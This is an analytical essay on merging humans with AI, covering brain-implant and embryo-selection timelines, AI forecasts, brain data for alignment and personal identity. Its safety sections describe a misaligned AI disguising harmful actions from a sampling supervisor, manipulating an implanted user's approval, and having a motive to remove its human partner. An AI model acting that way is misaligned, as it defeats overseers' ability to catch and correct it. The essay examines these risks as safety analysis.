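But the law would protect the judge's position whether or not the judge could match an AI. It might preserve only the appearance of human judgement. A judge who signed whatever the AI proposed would be only "ceremonially 'in the loop'", an arrangement that *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns against. The law also would not bind rivals in countries without such a rule.

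### Deeper integration and whose work it is

Advocates can reply that all of this concerns people who work beside an AI, whereas a true merger would remove the handover between them. The AI's contribution would be part of the person's own train of thought, so the person would not stop to read and approve it. No existing evidence rules this out.

Hyperdimensional describes a hypothetical AI that detects the connections between ideas in someone's mind, including some the person is barely aware of. It then has a model research and write the intended essay within seconds. The person would be much faster than any unaided writer, but the AI would have found the evidence, built the argument and chosen the words.

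One way to judge the person's contribution is to ask how the essay would differ if someone else had been connected to the same AI. The first person contributed something important if the thesis would have been different and reflected different experiences, but if the essay would have been much the same, it was mostly the AI's work. The implant may also have added little, since a typed instruction might convey the thesis almost as well. The same source describes an alternative in which the AI makes people aware of connections in their own minds. They would still have to develop those connections into an argument, so more of the result would be theirs, but it would take longer.

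The speed limit makes this trade-off severe. For the pair to work at even half the speed of an AI that has become 100 times faster, the person's part can take only about one hour of the original 100. If the AI becomes 1,000 times faster, the person can have only about six minutes. Someone who used those six minutes to choose the goal could still shape everything that followed, just as an architect may determine what a building looks like despite spending far fewer hours on it than the builders. But people can choose goals for an AI without merging with it.

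If the extended mind thesis is right, the AI might be part of the person, and its work and abilities would then count as the person's own. The merged person could match an AI alone in that sense, but counting abilities this way would not make the pair faster or more accurate. A rival could run the same AI without waiting for a human brain, and an employer who cared only about results would have no reason to prefer the merged person.

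Moravec proposed speeding up the human part by replacing the brain with a machine that could think a thousand times faster. This would remove the bottleneck if the machine's judgement were also as good as the AI's. It would also give up the biological brain, which most proposals for merging are meant to keep in use.

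## Whether implants or biological enhancement could arrive in time

The argument for merging with AI depends on whether healthy people could get implants that improve their thinking, or biotechnology could produce more capable people, before AI outperforms humans. Vance, who has visited Neuralink dozens of times since 2018, writes that he "cannot claim to know how fast things will progress" with either AI or implants. But implants have to go through trials and enhanced children would have to grow up, so it is possible to estimate the earliest date for each.

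### From a pivotal trial to elective surgery

According to Contrary Research, Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once the technology has proved consistently safe in patients. The LINK trial in people paralysed by ALS is an early stage of that route. It will have 20 participants, according to the Ukrainian news site Focus. The dates below assume that each stage begins when the previous one ends and that none fails. Neuralink plans 24 months of follow-up for LINK. The other durations are rough estimates based on how long trials of implanted devices usually take.

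| Stage | Duration | Finished by the end of |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink recruits and operates on the LINK participants | 1 year | 2027 |
| Researchers follow the participants | 2 years | 2029 |
| Neuralink applies to sell the implant and the FDA reviews the evidence | 1 year | 2030 |
| Surgeons try an enhancing implant in a few healthy volunteers | 2 years | 2032 |
| A pivotal trial tests it in more volunteers and follows them | 3 years | 2035 |
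| The FDA reviews the second application | 1 year | 2036 |

A company could save a few years by starting work with healthy volunteers while the medical trial was still running. American doctors may also use an FDA-approved device for unapproved purposes, so a willing surgeon could in principle implant one in a healthy person from about 2031. But the LINK implant reads intended movements and would not improve its buyer's reasoning. The fourth stage requires an implant that improves thinking, and no company has demonstrated one.

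Medical approval may also never lead to elective use. Deep brain stimulation delivers rapid electrical pulses through electrodes placed deep in the brain. The FDA approved it for tremor in 1997, Parkinson's disease in 2002 and epilepsy in 2018. Almost thirty years after the first approval, it is still a treatment for illness.

### The dates Neuralink has promised

Neuralink has usually been late. Musk expected the company to ask for permission to start human trials in 2020, according to MassDevice, and Virgin Radio Dubai reports that he predicted at least four times from 2019 that they would begin. But Neuralink did not apply until early 2022. The FDA rejected that application over several safety concerns, then gave permission in May 2023.

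On 31 December 2025 Musk promised "high-volume production" of implants in 2026 and an "almost entirely automated surgical procedure", as Becker's Hospital Review reported. He added that the threads would pass through the dura, the brain's protective membrane, so surgeons would no longer have to remove it. Eleven months later, Neuralink was advertising for a head of manufacturing. The number of participants had risen from 21 in late January to more than 30 in late November. That is about one a month, which is not high-volume production. In *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, Silverman mentions the surgical robot only for inserting the threads, which it already did for Arbaugh.

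Neuralink's waiting list has passed 10,000 people (zhangguanghua, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*, 2026), so demand is not what holds the company back. Musk said in July 2024 that a thousand patients would have implants by 2026 (Clubic, *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*). After the second operation, he forecast tens of thousands within five years and millions within ten (Teslarati). Neuralink gave investors a more modest target of 20,000 operations a year by 2031 (Health Tech World, *Neuralink targets 20,000 brain chip patients by 2031*, 2025). To get there from about a dozen a year, the company would have to more than quadruple its operations every year for five years.

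Blindsight, the planned visual implant, matters more for merging because it would write to the brain. In March 2025 Musk said a person would receive one by the end of that year. On 3 December 2026 he was still promising the first implant "soon", without giving a date or naming a patient, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que “pronto” llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* (2026). He describes the device as finished and awaiting regulatory approval in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness*. zhangguanghua expects an operation before the end of 2026, but notes that Neuralink has not registered any trial for restoring vision.

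The company also published targets for its hardware in June 2025. The Chinese news site Huanqiu lists them as 3,000 electrodes in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and more than 25,000 in 2028, when Neuralink hopes to start exploring deep integration with AI. IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability, Teases Blindsight Augment* (2026) reported that an implant with three times the present capability could be ready in 2026. The implant used in the LINK trial still has 1,024 electrodes. Even 25,000 would only let the device record from or stimulate more neurons, and engineers would still have to learn which signals to send to the brain.

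Neuralink came close to meeting one of its target dates. It planned to implant a device for decoding speech in the last quarter of 2025, and by late January 2026 it was describing the VOICE trial as recently launched, according to Tesla Mag. Its other delays have mostly run from one year to three or more, partly because regulators asked for more evidence. In 2018, Musk guessed that symbiosis with AI was about a decade away, which would put it around 2028. Given this record, the company's dates are better treated as the earliest possible dates than as the likely ones.

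### Selecting embryos

The biological route closest to ordinary medicine starts with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body. Parents often have several embryos and must choose which to transfer to the womb. A laboratory can read the DNA in a few cells from each embryo and add up the effects of thousands of genetic variants, each linked to a tiny difference in test scores. The total is called a polygenic score. Choosing the embryo with the highest score does not change any genes, so parents can do no better than the best embryo in that batch.

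The expected gain in IQ over an average embryo of the same parents is roughly:

gain = 15 × √(r² ÷ 2) × z

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and r² is the share of the differences in IQ between people that the score predicts. The formula halves r² because embryos of the same parents vary genetically about half as much as unrelated people do. The last term, z, is how many standard deviations the best embryo is typically above the average. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100, so each extra embryo helps less.

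In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then add about 11.5 points, and choosing the best of 100 about 18.8. Their assumption is mathematically equivalent to having a genetic score that predicts half of the differences in IQ, far more than any existing score can. They were estimating what selection might achieve once geneticists knew much more.

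Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* that selecting embryos with the scores then available would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average. The formula gives that result for five embryos and a score that predicts 4 per cent of the differences in IQ. Individual results would vary widely around this average. The researchers also found that in large families with adult children, the child with the highest score for height usually wasn't the tallest.

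The Guardian reported in October 2024 that Heliospect, an American start-up, was telling prospective customers that choosing among ten embryos would add more than six IQ points on average. That would require a genetic score that predicts about 14 per cent of the differences in IQ between people. Such scores also tend to predict less well among siblings than among strangers, because they partly pick up the effects of the homes that parents provide.

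Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeating the selection without waiting for each generation to grow up. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine them to make new embryos, and select again. Five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten might raise IQ by as much as 65 points. Biologists have bred mice from eggs made from stem cells, but a human programme would need safe eggs and sperm, and genetic scores that stayed accurate for combinations of genes no living person has.

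None of these methods shortens childhood. If parents select an embryo in the middle of 2027, the child will be born in the spring of 2028 and turn 18 in 2046. That child would start work in about 2050 after a four-year degree, or might finish a doctorate in about 2056. Better scores in the 2030s would help only people who start work even later.

### Editing embryos and adding brain tissue

Editing could in principle go further than selection, because it can introduce variants that neither parent has. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first children from edited embryos, which he had tried to make resistant to HIV. He later went to prison. MIT Technology Review reported in October 2025 that a new American company, Preventive, had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. The company says it aims to prevent disease, where correcting a single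 gene can make a large difference. Intelligence, by contrast, depends on thousands of variants, and editors would have to change many of them without damaging anything else. Congress has also for years barred the FDA from considering trials that involve edited embryos. Edited children would take as long to grow up as selected ones.

Brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, could avoid that delay because adults might be able to receive them. *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids* (Revah et al., 2022) describes transplanting human organoids into the brains of newborn rats. The human neurons connected with the rats' own and responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. Stimulating the human neurons could also influence the rats' search for a reward. These results make it plausible that added tissue could join a working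 circuit, and doctors might one day use it to repair damage. They are not evidence that more tissue would help a healthy adult think better.

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, compares implants and brain organoids in a simple mathematical model. The model counts a decision as a person's own only if the brain does the processing that makes it theirs. In the model, a brain can exchange only so much information with an external machine, so improving the machine eventually stops helping people make decisions of their own. Organoids raise this limit by enlarging the brain, but Kitamura assumes that larger organoids also pose a greater risk to identity. Kitamura favours combining organoids with implants.

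In the same model, AI's ability grows exponentially. It passes that of unaided people at one date and that of people with implants at a later one. The time between these dates follows from the model's assumptions:

time gained = D × log₂ m

where D is the time AI takes to double its ability and m is the factor by which the enhancement multiplies a person's. If AI doubled its ability every year, an implant that made people ten times as capable would keep them ahead for 3.3 years. Doubling the implant's effect would add only one more. The model contains no data, and human and artificial abilities may not fit on a single scale. But if AI does improve exponentially, any enhancement with a fixed effect only postpones the date at which AI overtakes people.

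### Forecasts for AI

Some of the earliest dates come from companies that build AI. Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, expects that if the present trend holds, systems in 2027 will be able to do tasks that take a person weeks. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration*, sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the probability of an AI building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and 60 per cent by the end of 2028.

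On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined predictions in July 2026 were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Weakly general AI means a single system that can pass tests such as holding a conversation, taking a school mathematics exam and playing an old video game. A general AI system must also pass a long, adversarial Turing test and assemble a complicated model car, among other things.

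*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives later dates for artificial general intelligence. The median forecast is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100. The definition is demanding, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

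These forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest, because an AI could design its successor in 2028 and still be worse than a good lawyer or therapist. But they do still disagree. Anthropic's forecast extends a trend in which the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. METR, the research organisation behind the best-known measurements, calls its results unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, so the trend is hard to check where it matters most. The Forecasting Research Institute, judging by recent benchmark results, thinks its own median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

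### Could AI speed up neurotechnology?

An advocate of merging can reply that the projected dates for implants are based on human researchers working at the usual speed. AI already decodes the signals from Neuralink's implants, and future systems might design better electrodes, work out how the brain encodes information and find the flaws in a device before anyone implants it.

This could save years of laboratory work, but much of the route to elective surgery is spent waiting to see how people fare. Following participants after their operations takes about five of the ten years in the schedule above. If AI made everything else ten times faster, the other five years would shrink to six months, and the whole route would take five and a half years. Regulators might accept shorter follow-up if simulations became very reliable, but they would first need long trials to check the simulations. Researchers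 can't observe a slow reaction of brain tissue to an electrode before it happens, and faster research would not make a child born in 2028 grow up any sooner.

Enhancements that depend on AI research may also come too late. An AI that could work out how to extend human thought would probably already be better than people at a great deal of scientific research, so the enhancements would arrive around the time AI was overtaking the people they were meant to help keep up. They could still arrive soon enough if AI became excellent at neuroscience well before it became good at everything else, or if people kept their influence for a decade or two after AI surpassed them, for example through property and law.

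### Slowing AI to gain time

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, and suggest using the time to make people more intelligent. They hope that much smarter researchers, rather than competing with superintelligence, could work out how to build one that doesn't kill everyone, a problem they consider too hard for today's scientists.

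A few hundred exceptional researchers might be enough for this goal, so it doesn't require millions of operations, but each researcher would need a large gain. The 2.5 points that Karavani and colleagues found would hardly change which problems a scientist can solve, so the plan needs repeated selection, extensive editing or some method for adults that nobody has yet shown to work. If the plan relied on embryos, the halt would have to last more than twenty years.

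The slowdowns that AI companies discussed in 2026 are on a different scale. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, according to the news agency ANI. OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks that summer, and in September it stopped training its latest models until it had better safeguards. These measures give engineers time to make particular systems safer. A delay of months would barely affect whether implants arrive in time, although a company that accepted pacing might more readily accept a longer delay later.

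Governments would have to enforce a twenty-year halt, and CBS News reported that Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Every country with enough computing power would have to take part for longer than most governments last. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a halt may be necessary even if it is politically unlikely, and that public opinion could change quickly after a disaster. That is a fair reply about whether to attempt a halt, but people deciding now whether to count on enhancement can't assume one will happen.

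The two replies also conflict. The first relies on rapid progress in AI to improve neurotechnology, and the second, a halt, would end much of that progress. Governments could try to exempt specialised systems for medicine and biology, but they would then have to decide which systems were too general and keep companies from using the exemption to build them.

### Fast, middle and slow forecasts

If the fast forecasts are right and AI can take over its own development by about 2028, neither implants nor biological enhancement will be ready. Researchers will still be following the LINK participants, and the child from the 2027 embryo will be a baby. People will have to rely on ordinary tools, institutions and laws, and only a long slowdown could give enhancement enough time to arrive.

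A middle forecast puts general AI in about 2032, when the child will be four. By then, paralysed people may be able to buy an implant, and a few healthy volunteers might be trying the first one designed for enhancement, if it has been invented. Help from AI matters most in this case, because several years of increasingly capable research systems could speed up the enhancing implant's development. Even so, it would reach its first users just as AI reached the level they had hoped to match.

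If general AI takes until 2050, implants have time to arrive. Elective surgery could become available more than ten years behind schedule and still come before general AI, and people could have years of practice with the devices. The child from the 2027 embryo would be 22 and starting work, probably with an advantage too small for an employer to notice. Children born through better methods developed in the 2030s would be teenagers or just entering adulthood. Time would no longer be the main obstacle to merging, but an implant would still have to make its user at least as capable as an AI working alone, and keep doing so as AI improved after 2050.

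## Whether merging would make AI safer

Merging might be worth doing even if it left people slower than AI, provided it made AI safer. Musk said in 2017 that a fast interface "maybe solves the control problem", and Altman's hope for "one team" suggests a similar view. *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a fuller version of the argument that Musk gave in 2016. He said that if everyone who wanted a link to AI could have one, nobody would need to worry about an "evil dictator AI", because "we are the AI collectively".

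The post adds that this strategy seems "quite unpopular" among people who work on AI safety. Part of the problem is that its advocates haven't explained how it would work. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav found no detailed explanation and tried to construct the best case for and against it. Researchers call an AI aligned if it tries to do what people want. A brain link might help with alignment by giving an AI more accurate information about what people want, by letting people supervise faster systems, by tying the AI's fate to a person's, or by making safety researchers more capable.

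### Reading what people want

Companies already use people's ratings to train AI models to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. Brain signals could supplement or replace those ratings. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used decoded brain signals to reward a simulated robot arm as it learned to move objects around obstacles. The arm did much better than one that received only occasional rewards, and about as well as one with a detailed reward that engineers had written by hand. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) used scalp recordings of the brain's response to noticing an error. Recordings from nearly all 12 participants sped up learning, even when the decoder was only moderately accurate.

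Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes extending this to the large models behind chatbots. What people write and do reflects only part of their brain activity. Brain recordings might capture some of the rest, and a model trained on them could learn about human judgement from more than text. Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, would save the scarce recordings for the training steps where they matter most. The paper is theoretical and reports no such model.

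*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) examines the idea in more detail. Ordinary feedback rewards a model for reaching the right answer, and brain data might also reward it for getting there as a person would. This could be most useful where people find it hard to explain or label what they are doing, as with moral judgements. To be worth collecting, brain data would have to reveal something that behaviour can't, or supply more information for the same money. Speech carries about 39 bits per second and is far cheaper to record. In the results the paper collects, electrodes in or on the brain reached about 7 to 13 bits per second, and functional ultrasound reached less than 0.1, though from a very small part of the brain.

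Mineault and colleagues had seen no clear demonstration that training on brain data improves a model in a way directly relevant to safety. They mention one attempt to train language models on scans of people making moral decisions, which found no effect, perhaps because there was too little data. A later paper, *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025), reports gains of up to 50 per cent in how well a model predicts brain responses to speech. This measure is called "brain alignment", but a model could score highly on it without sharing anyone's values.

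More data would not determine whether the AI cares about what it learns, just as a con artist may understand a victim's wishes perfectly without caring about them. In the forum thread *Brain computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI*, niplav rejects the premise that alignment is difficult because AI would struggle to understand human values. Carl Shulman writes in a comment on the LessWrong post *We have to Upgrade* that an advanced AI that was trying to help would understand very well what people meant when they spoke to it.

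An advocate can fairly reply that rewards shape what a system pursues as well as what it knows, so brain data has a real chance of being useful. However, the robot arm learned to do whatever produced a favourable signal, and a more capable system trained in the same way might learn to avoid only the mistakes that the person notices. The signal may also be a poor guide to what someone wants on reflection. A man who is trying to stop smoking still craves a cigarette, and niplav doubts that the brain keeps ultimate values clearly separate from habits and means to an end.

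None of this requires a merger, because a few hundred volunteers could supply the recordings and everyone else could use the resulting AI through a keyboard.

### Supervising faster systems

A supervisor with a brain link might follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and stop the AI when a plan went wrong. Suppose an AI takes 1,000 actions an hour, ten of them harmful, and a supervisor checks 50 of them at random. She sees 5 per cent of the actions and has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing at least one harmful one. If an implant doubles her speed, she sees 10 per cent, and her chance rises to about 65 per cent.

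That is a worthwhile improvement, but it may not last. If the AI doubles its pace and still takes only ten harmful actions an hour, her chance falls back to 40 per cent. This is niplav's main reason for doubting brain interfaces as a safety measure. As in Kitamura's model, a fixed gain helps only temporarily while AI keeps improving. The calculation also assumes that she can recognise a harmful action. If a system can make a harmful action look harmless, she could check every action and still miss it.

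A link might also let people take over the parts of an AI most likely to go wrong, which niplav suggests identifying first. If people did the long-term planning, for example, the AI would take only short steps towards goals they had set. This could make a system safer without anyone having to watch every action. But people can also write plans at a keyboard, and a developer in a hurry could let the AI do its own planning.

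### Tying the AI's fate to a person's

Altman's "one team" would require both a fast connection and an AI that wants what its human partner wants. Strad, a recent graduate writing on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, suggests that if an AI were part of a person, its motives would be tied to that person's more strongly than any programmer could arrange. Strad describes much of this as speculation based on intuition.

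The writer Tim Urban, whose 2017 essay on Neuralink niplav quotes, explains Musk's version with an analogy. People say "I'm hungry" rather than attributing the hunger to their limbic system, a set of brain regions involved in emotion and appetite. Similarly, a person whose implanted AI solved a problem would feel that they had solved it themselves. niplav replies that the limbic system is a poor comparison because it isn't a more intelligent agent with goals different from those of the rest of the brain. The analogy also concerns how the arrangement feels to the person, and a solution could feel like one's own while serving someone else's purpose.

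Sharing a person's body could give an AI a reason to keep her alive, because an AI that ran only on an implant powered by her body would stop when she died. It would have a reason to protect her health but not to respect her wishes, much as a kidnapper needs a hostage alive. If copies of the AI also ran in a data centre, it might lose nothing when she died.

niplav argues that a misaligned AI would even have a motive to get rid of its human partner. Whatever the AI was trying to achieve, a person who could override it would be an obstacle. The argument assumes an AI that pursues some goal as far as it can, which may not describe every future system. If it does, though, merging helps only when the AI is already aligned. In a comment quoted beneath niplav's post, Shulman calls the plan superfluous for this reason, since it "basically requires having aligned AGI to link with". AGI stands for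 artificial general intelligence.

The comments also contain a better version of the proposal, from a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy. An extension built on the same principles as the brain, and integrated with it gradually, might leave someone roughly human-like with their original values. No separate AI would then have goals that could conflict with the person's. But engineers couldn't build this extension from today's AI, and Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that even small differences from the brain could produce "cyborg values".

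Even a successful merger would only make the merged AIs safe. A company could still run a misaligned system that nobody had merged with. Belonging to the same group also doesn't guarantee peace, since humans fight wars with each other.

### When the AI can change the person

Software already controls the brain stimulation that some patients receive. In adaptive deep brain stimulation, as *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) explains, an algorithm responds to signals from the patient's brain to keep the symptoms of a movement disorder stable. These algorithms do one narrow job, whereas an AI merged with a person would have similar access to the brain but could plan and might have goals of its own.

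Such access would undermine the usual evidence that an AI is safe, which is that people approve of what it does. Suppose a woman thinks an AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and would approve 95 per cent of an aligned AI's proposals but only 20 per cent of a misaligned one's. When she approves a proposal, the probability that the AI is aligned rises from 50 per cent to 95 ÷ (95 + 20), or about 83 per cent. But if a misaligned AI could adjust her reactions until she approved 95 per cent of its proposals too, her approval would leave the probability at 50 per cent, even though she might feel more certain than before.

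AI doesn't need an implant to influence people. Russell (2019), in the New York Times, describes social media algorithms that increase clicks by manipulating what people prefer. But people have long experience of others trying to deceive them with words, and niplav points out that the brain has no comparable defence against an attack on its neurons. Connecting an implant to only a few brain regions might not protect the rest, because the regions are connected to each other. A commenter on *Biological superintelligence* calls this the "Dr. Octopus" problem, after the Spider-Man villain whose mechanical arms take control of him.

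A link that only reads the brain would keep an AI from tampering with it directly, but the AI could still learn a great deal about how to persuade its user. Having people without implants check the judgement of those who have them would be sensible, but the safety would then come from the people who had not merged. Shulman advises against giving an AI that one doesn't trust the ability to read and write to human brains, which a merger as close as Musk describes would seem to require.

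### Making safety researchers more able

Brain interfaces could also help indirectly, by improving the people who work on alignment. According to *The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach* (Berg, 2023), the consulting firm AE Studio originally planned to spend its profits on interfaces that would greatly enhance human agency. *We have to Upgrade* calls for more of this work but is pessimistic about the timing. Its guess in 2023 was that people would keep control of AI for about six years and that upgrading the human mind would take about 15.

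Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, thinks the proposed enhancements would let people keep up with advanced AI for a few weeks or months at most. They would be useful for making better early decisions, above all about how to align the first very capable systems. Even that would require an implant that improves reasoning, and *Not prosthetics*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, argues that the medical market won't push the leading companies to develop one.

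If such an implant existed, the developers of dangerous AI could use it too. Suppose alignment would take ten years to solve and dangerous AI would take six years to build. If implants doubled the speed of both kinds of research, alignment would take five years and dangerous AI three, so the solution would still come too late. If only the alignment researchers had implants, they would finish in five years, a year before dangerous AI was built.

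niplav considers two ways in which the benefit might favour safety. A company that was concerned about alignment could supply its implants only to safety researchers, although it would have to keep its lead over competitors and turn away many paying customers. Or clearer thinking might lead some developers to conclude that their work was too dangerous to continue. That depends on whether they build risky systems because they have misunderstood the arguments or because they have other motives, such as money or fear of a rival.

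Slowing AI development would give enhanced researchers more time, and Shulman suggests that brain interfaces might help slow it. If the interfaces could show whether the American and Chinese leaders were telling the truth about an AI treaty, each side would have less reason to fear that the other was cheating. But current decoders are far from able to detect a lie about a secret programme, and a leader might sincerely deny a project that officials had hidden.

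### Russell's objection

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has objected that if people need brain surgery to survive a technology they made, they probably made a mistake earlier. In a New York Times article, he argues that the basic error in AI is building machines to pursue a fixed objective, which benefits people only if they specify what they want completely and correctly. He writes that "we lose" if people give the wrong objective to a machine more intelligent than they are.

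Connecting a brain to a machine with the wrong objective would leave that objective unchanged and give the machine a new way to pursue it. This would be so even if it is too late to avoid the error, as Altman might argue, since he thinks the development of superhuman AI "probably cannot be stopped". Merging is therefore unlike getting vaccinated against a virus that has escaped from a laboratory, which would protect people even though the escape should never have happened.

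The uses of brain interfaces that could still make AI safer despite these objections do not require merging. Brain recordings could improve training if they contain information that behaviour doesn't reveal, and if the AI learns to pursue people's wishes and not just the signal. Faster supervision could make a fairly safe system somewhat safer. Making researchers more capable would help if it advanced alignment more than it advanced dangerous AI. Tying an AI's fate to a person's does require merging, but it is safe only if the AI is already aligned. Anyone who wants to merge therefore has good reason to wait until researchers can verify the AI's goals without relying on the approval of people connected to it.

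## Whether the merged person would be the same person

Even if researchers verified that an AI's goals were harmless, merging with it could still end the life of the person who chose to merge, because the resulting being might be somebody else. Moravec's imagined patient has the surgery to go on living, so it matters whether the mind left running on the computer is the patient or only someone very like the patient.

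### The same person and a similar one

In *The Unimportance of Identity*, the philosopher Derek Parfit separates qualitative identity, which is exact likeness, from numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing. His example is two white billiard balls, which may be exactly alike but are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it looks different but remains the same ball. Similarly, a man who says that marriage made him a different person means that his character changed. He is still numerically the same person, because he had to go on existing in order to change.

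A promise of survival is about numerical identity. David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, the twin would have the same kinds of thoughts and feelings, but Chalmers would be dead. A merger that ended with such a twin would not have kept the customer alive.

### What keeps a person in existence

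Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a person to survive. On bodily accounts, a person survives as long as their living body does or, in some versions, their brain. An implant that works alongside the brain would then not threaten the person's survival, but replacing brain tissue might.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early 20th century favor some version of the psychological continuity view. On this view, a future being is Maya if it inherits her memories, beliefs, preferences and ability to reason in the right way. These philosophers disagree about whether the same brain has to carry these traits. If it doesn't, she could in principle continue to exist in silicon hardware.

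Kurzweil holds a computational version of this account, in which a person is a pattern. In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, an extract from her book *Artificial You* (2019), Susan Schneider quotes him comparing himself to the shape that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The water changes constantly while the shape persists, just as the molecules in his brain change while their organisation persists. If he is right, survival depends on that organisation continuing, whatever material carries it.

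Parfit thinks a person's existence consists in a body and a series of connected thoughts and experiences, with no soul or anything else added. Once someone knows everything that will happen to the body and the thoughts, the question "Will that be me?" may have no answer and doesn't need one. He compares it to asking whether a stereo is still the same system after its owner has replaced half the components. He thinks people should care about psychological continuity rather than identity. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, notes that Parfit allowed this continuity to have any cause, so artificial parts could provide it.

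Parfit supports this by imagining a patient whose brain cells all have a fatal defect. Surgeons could replace them with healthy replicas in a hundred operations, a hundredth of the brain at a time, or they could remove all the old cells in one operation before inserting the new ones. If survival requires the same brain to continue, the patient survives the first procedure but not the second. Both procedures leave a person with the same new cells, and they differ only in the order of removal and insertion. Parfit concludes that so slight a difference cannot matter in itself, even if it determines whether the patient still exists.

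The philosopher Mark Johnston objected that small facts can matter because of what they add up to. If staying alive is important, then so is whatever staying alive consists in, however trivial it looks by itself. Parfit answered that this gives more weight to the word "alive" than to what happens. Many people find his answer hard to accept. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that Chalmers cites, only 38 per cent leaned towards the view that someone survives when a machine destroys them and builds a duplicate from new matter, while 31 per cent leaned towards the view that the person dies.

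### Schneider's warning

Schneider imagines a shop in 2045 called the Centre for Mind Design, where customers order brain enhancements from a menu. "Human Calculator" provides exceptional mathematical ability, and "Hive Mind" lets people experience the innermost thoughts of those they love. She thinks that a customer who bought enough of these could die without anyone noticing. Her argument has roughly four steps:

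1. Some properties are essential to a person, who ceases to exist without them.
2. Radical enhancement could remove an essential property, by replacing the brain or by changing the mind too much.
3. The being left afterwards might believe it was the original person even if it was not.
4. Someone who chose radical enhancement could therefore end their own life without knowing it.

The step most open to dispute is the claim that enhancement could remove something essential to a person. This is plausible for an operation that replaces the brain, if people are their brains. It is harder to judge for changes to the mind, because nobody has a good way to say how many changes are too many. A child who grows up to be a mathematics professor changes enormously but is still the same person. A sudden change of the same size might be different, but then the danger would lie in the speed or the lack of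 continuity, and people could reduce it by getting enhancements one at a time.

Schneider also has a more specific argument against treating a person as nothing but a pattern. In Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He lies in the scanner looking forward to his new life, but when the scan ends he still has the tumour, and the android starts that life instead. Both have Jake's pattern, so both would be Jake if a person were only a pattern, yet the android and the dying man are two people.

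An advocate of the pattern account could add the condition that a person must follow an unbroken path through space and time. The man who climbs out of the scanner meets this condition, but the android does not. Schneider thinks the condition would rule out every kind of uploading as a way to survive. It certainly rules out the scan, but whether it rules out replacing Jake's neurons one by one inside his own head is much less clear, since he would then follow as continuous a path as anyone else.

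### Why Chalmers prefers gradual replacement

Chalmers agrees with Moravec that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up the biological brain entirely. In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", the 2010 paper from which *Mind Uploading* is taken, he asks how they could do so and survive. One method would freeze the brain, scan it layer by layer and load the result into a computer, destroying the original brain in the process. Another would scan the brain and leave it intact, though no existing technology is close to doing this. In gradual uploading, tiny devices would each learn to imitate one neuron and then replace it, until no original neurons remained.

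The best argument against scanning that destroys the brain comes from scanning that leaves it intact. Suppose that after such a scan of Dave, there is BioDave, who has the original brain, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer. Most people would think that BioDave is Dave and should keep his house and friends, and that DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could turn DigiDave into Dave.

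Gradual replacement supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with a circuit that does exactly the same job. It is hard to believe that any one operation kills him, and if he survives each of them, he survives all 100. A critic could reply that survival comes in degrees and that Dave dies slowly. Chalmers answers that people's brains also replace their matter over the years, and few think this is killing them. He adds that Dave's stream of consciousness could continue unbroken throughout, which he considers an extremely strong reason to say that Dave is still the same person.

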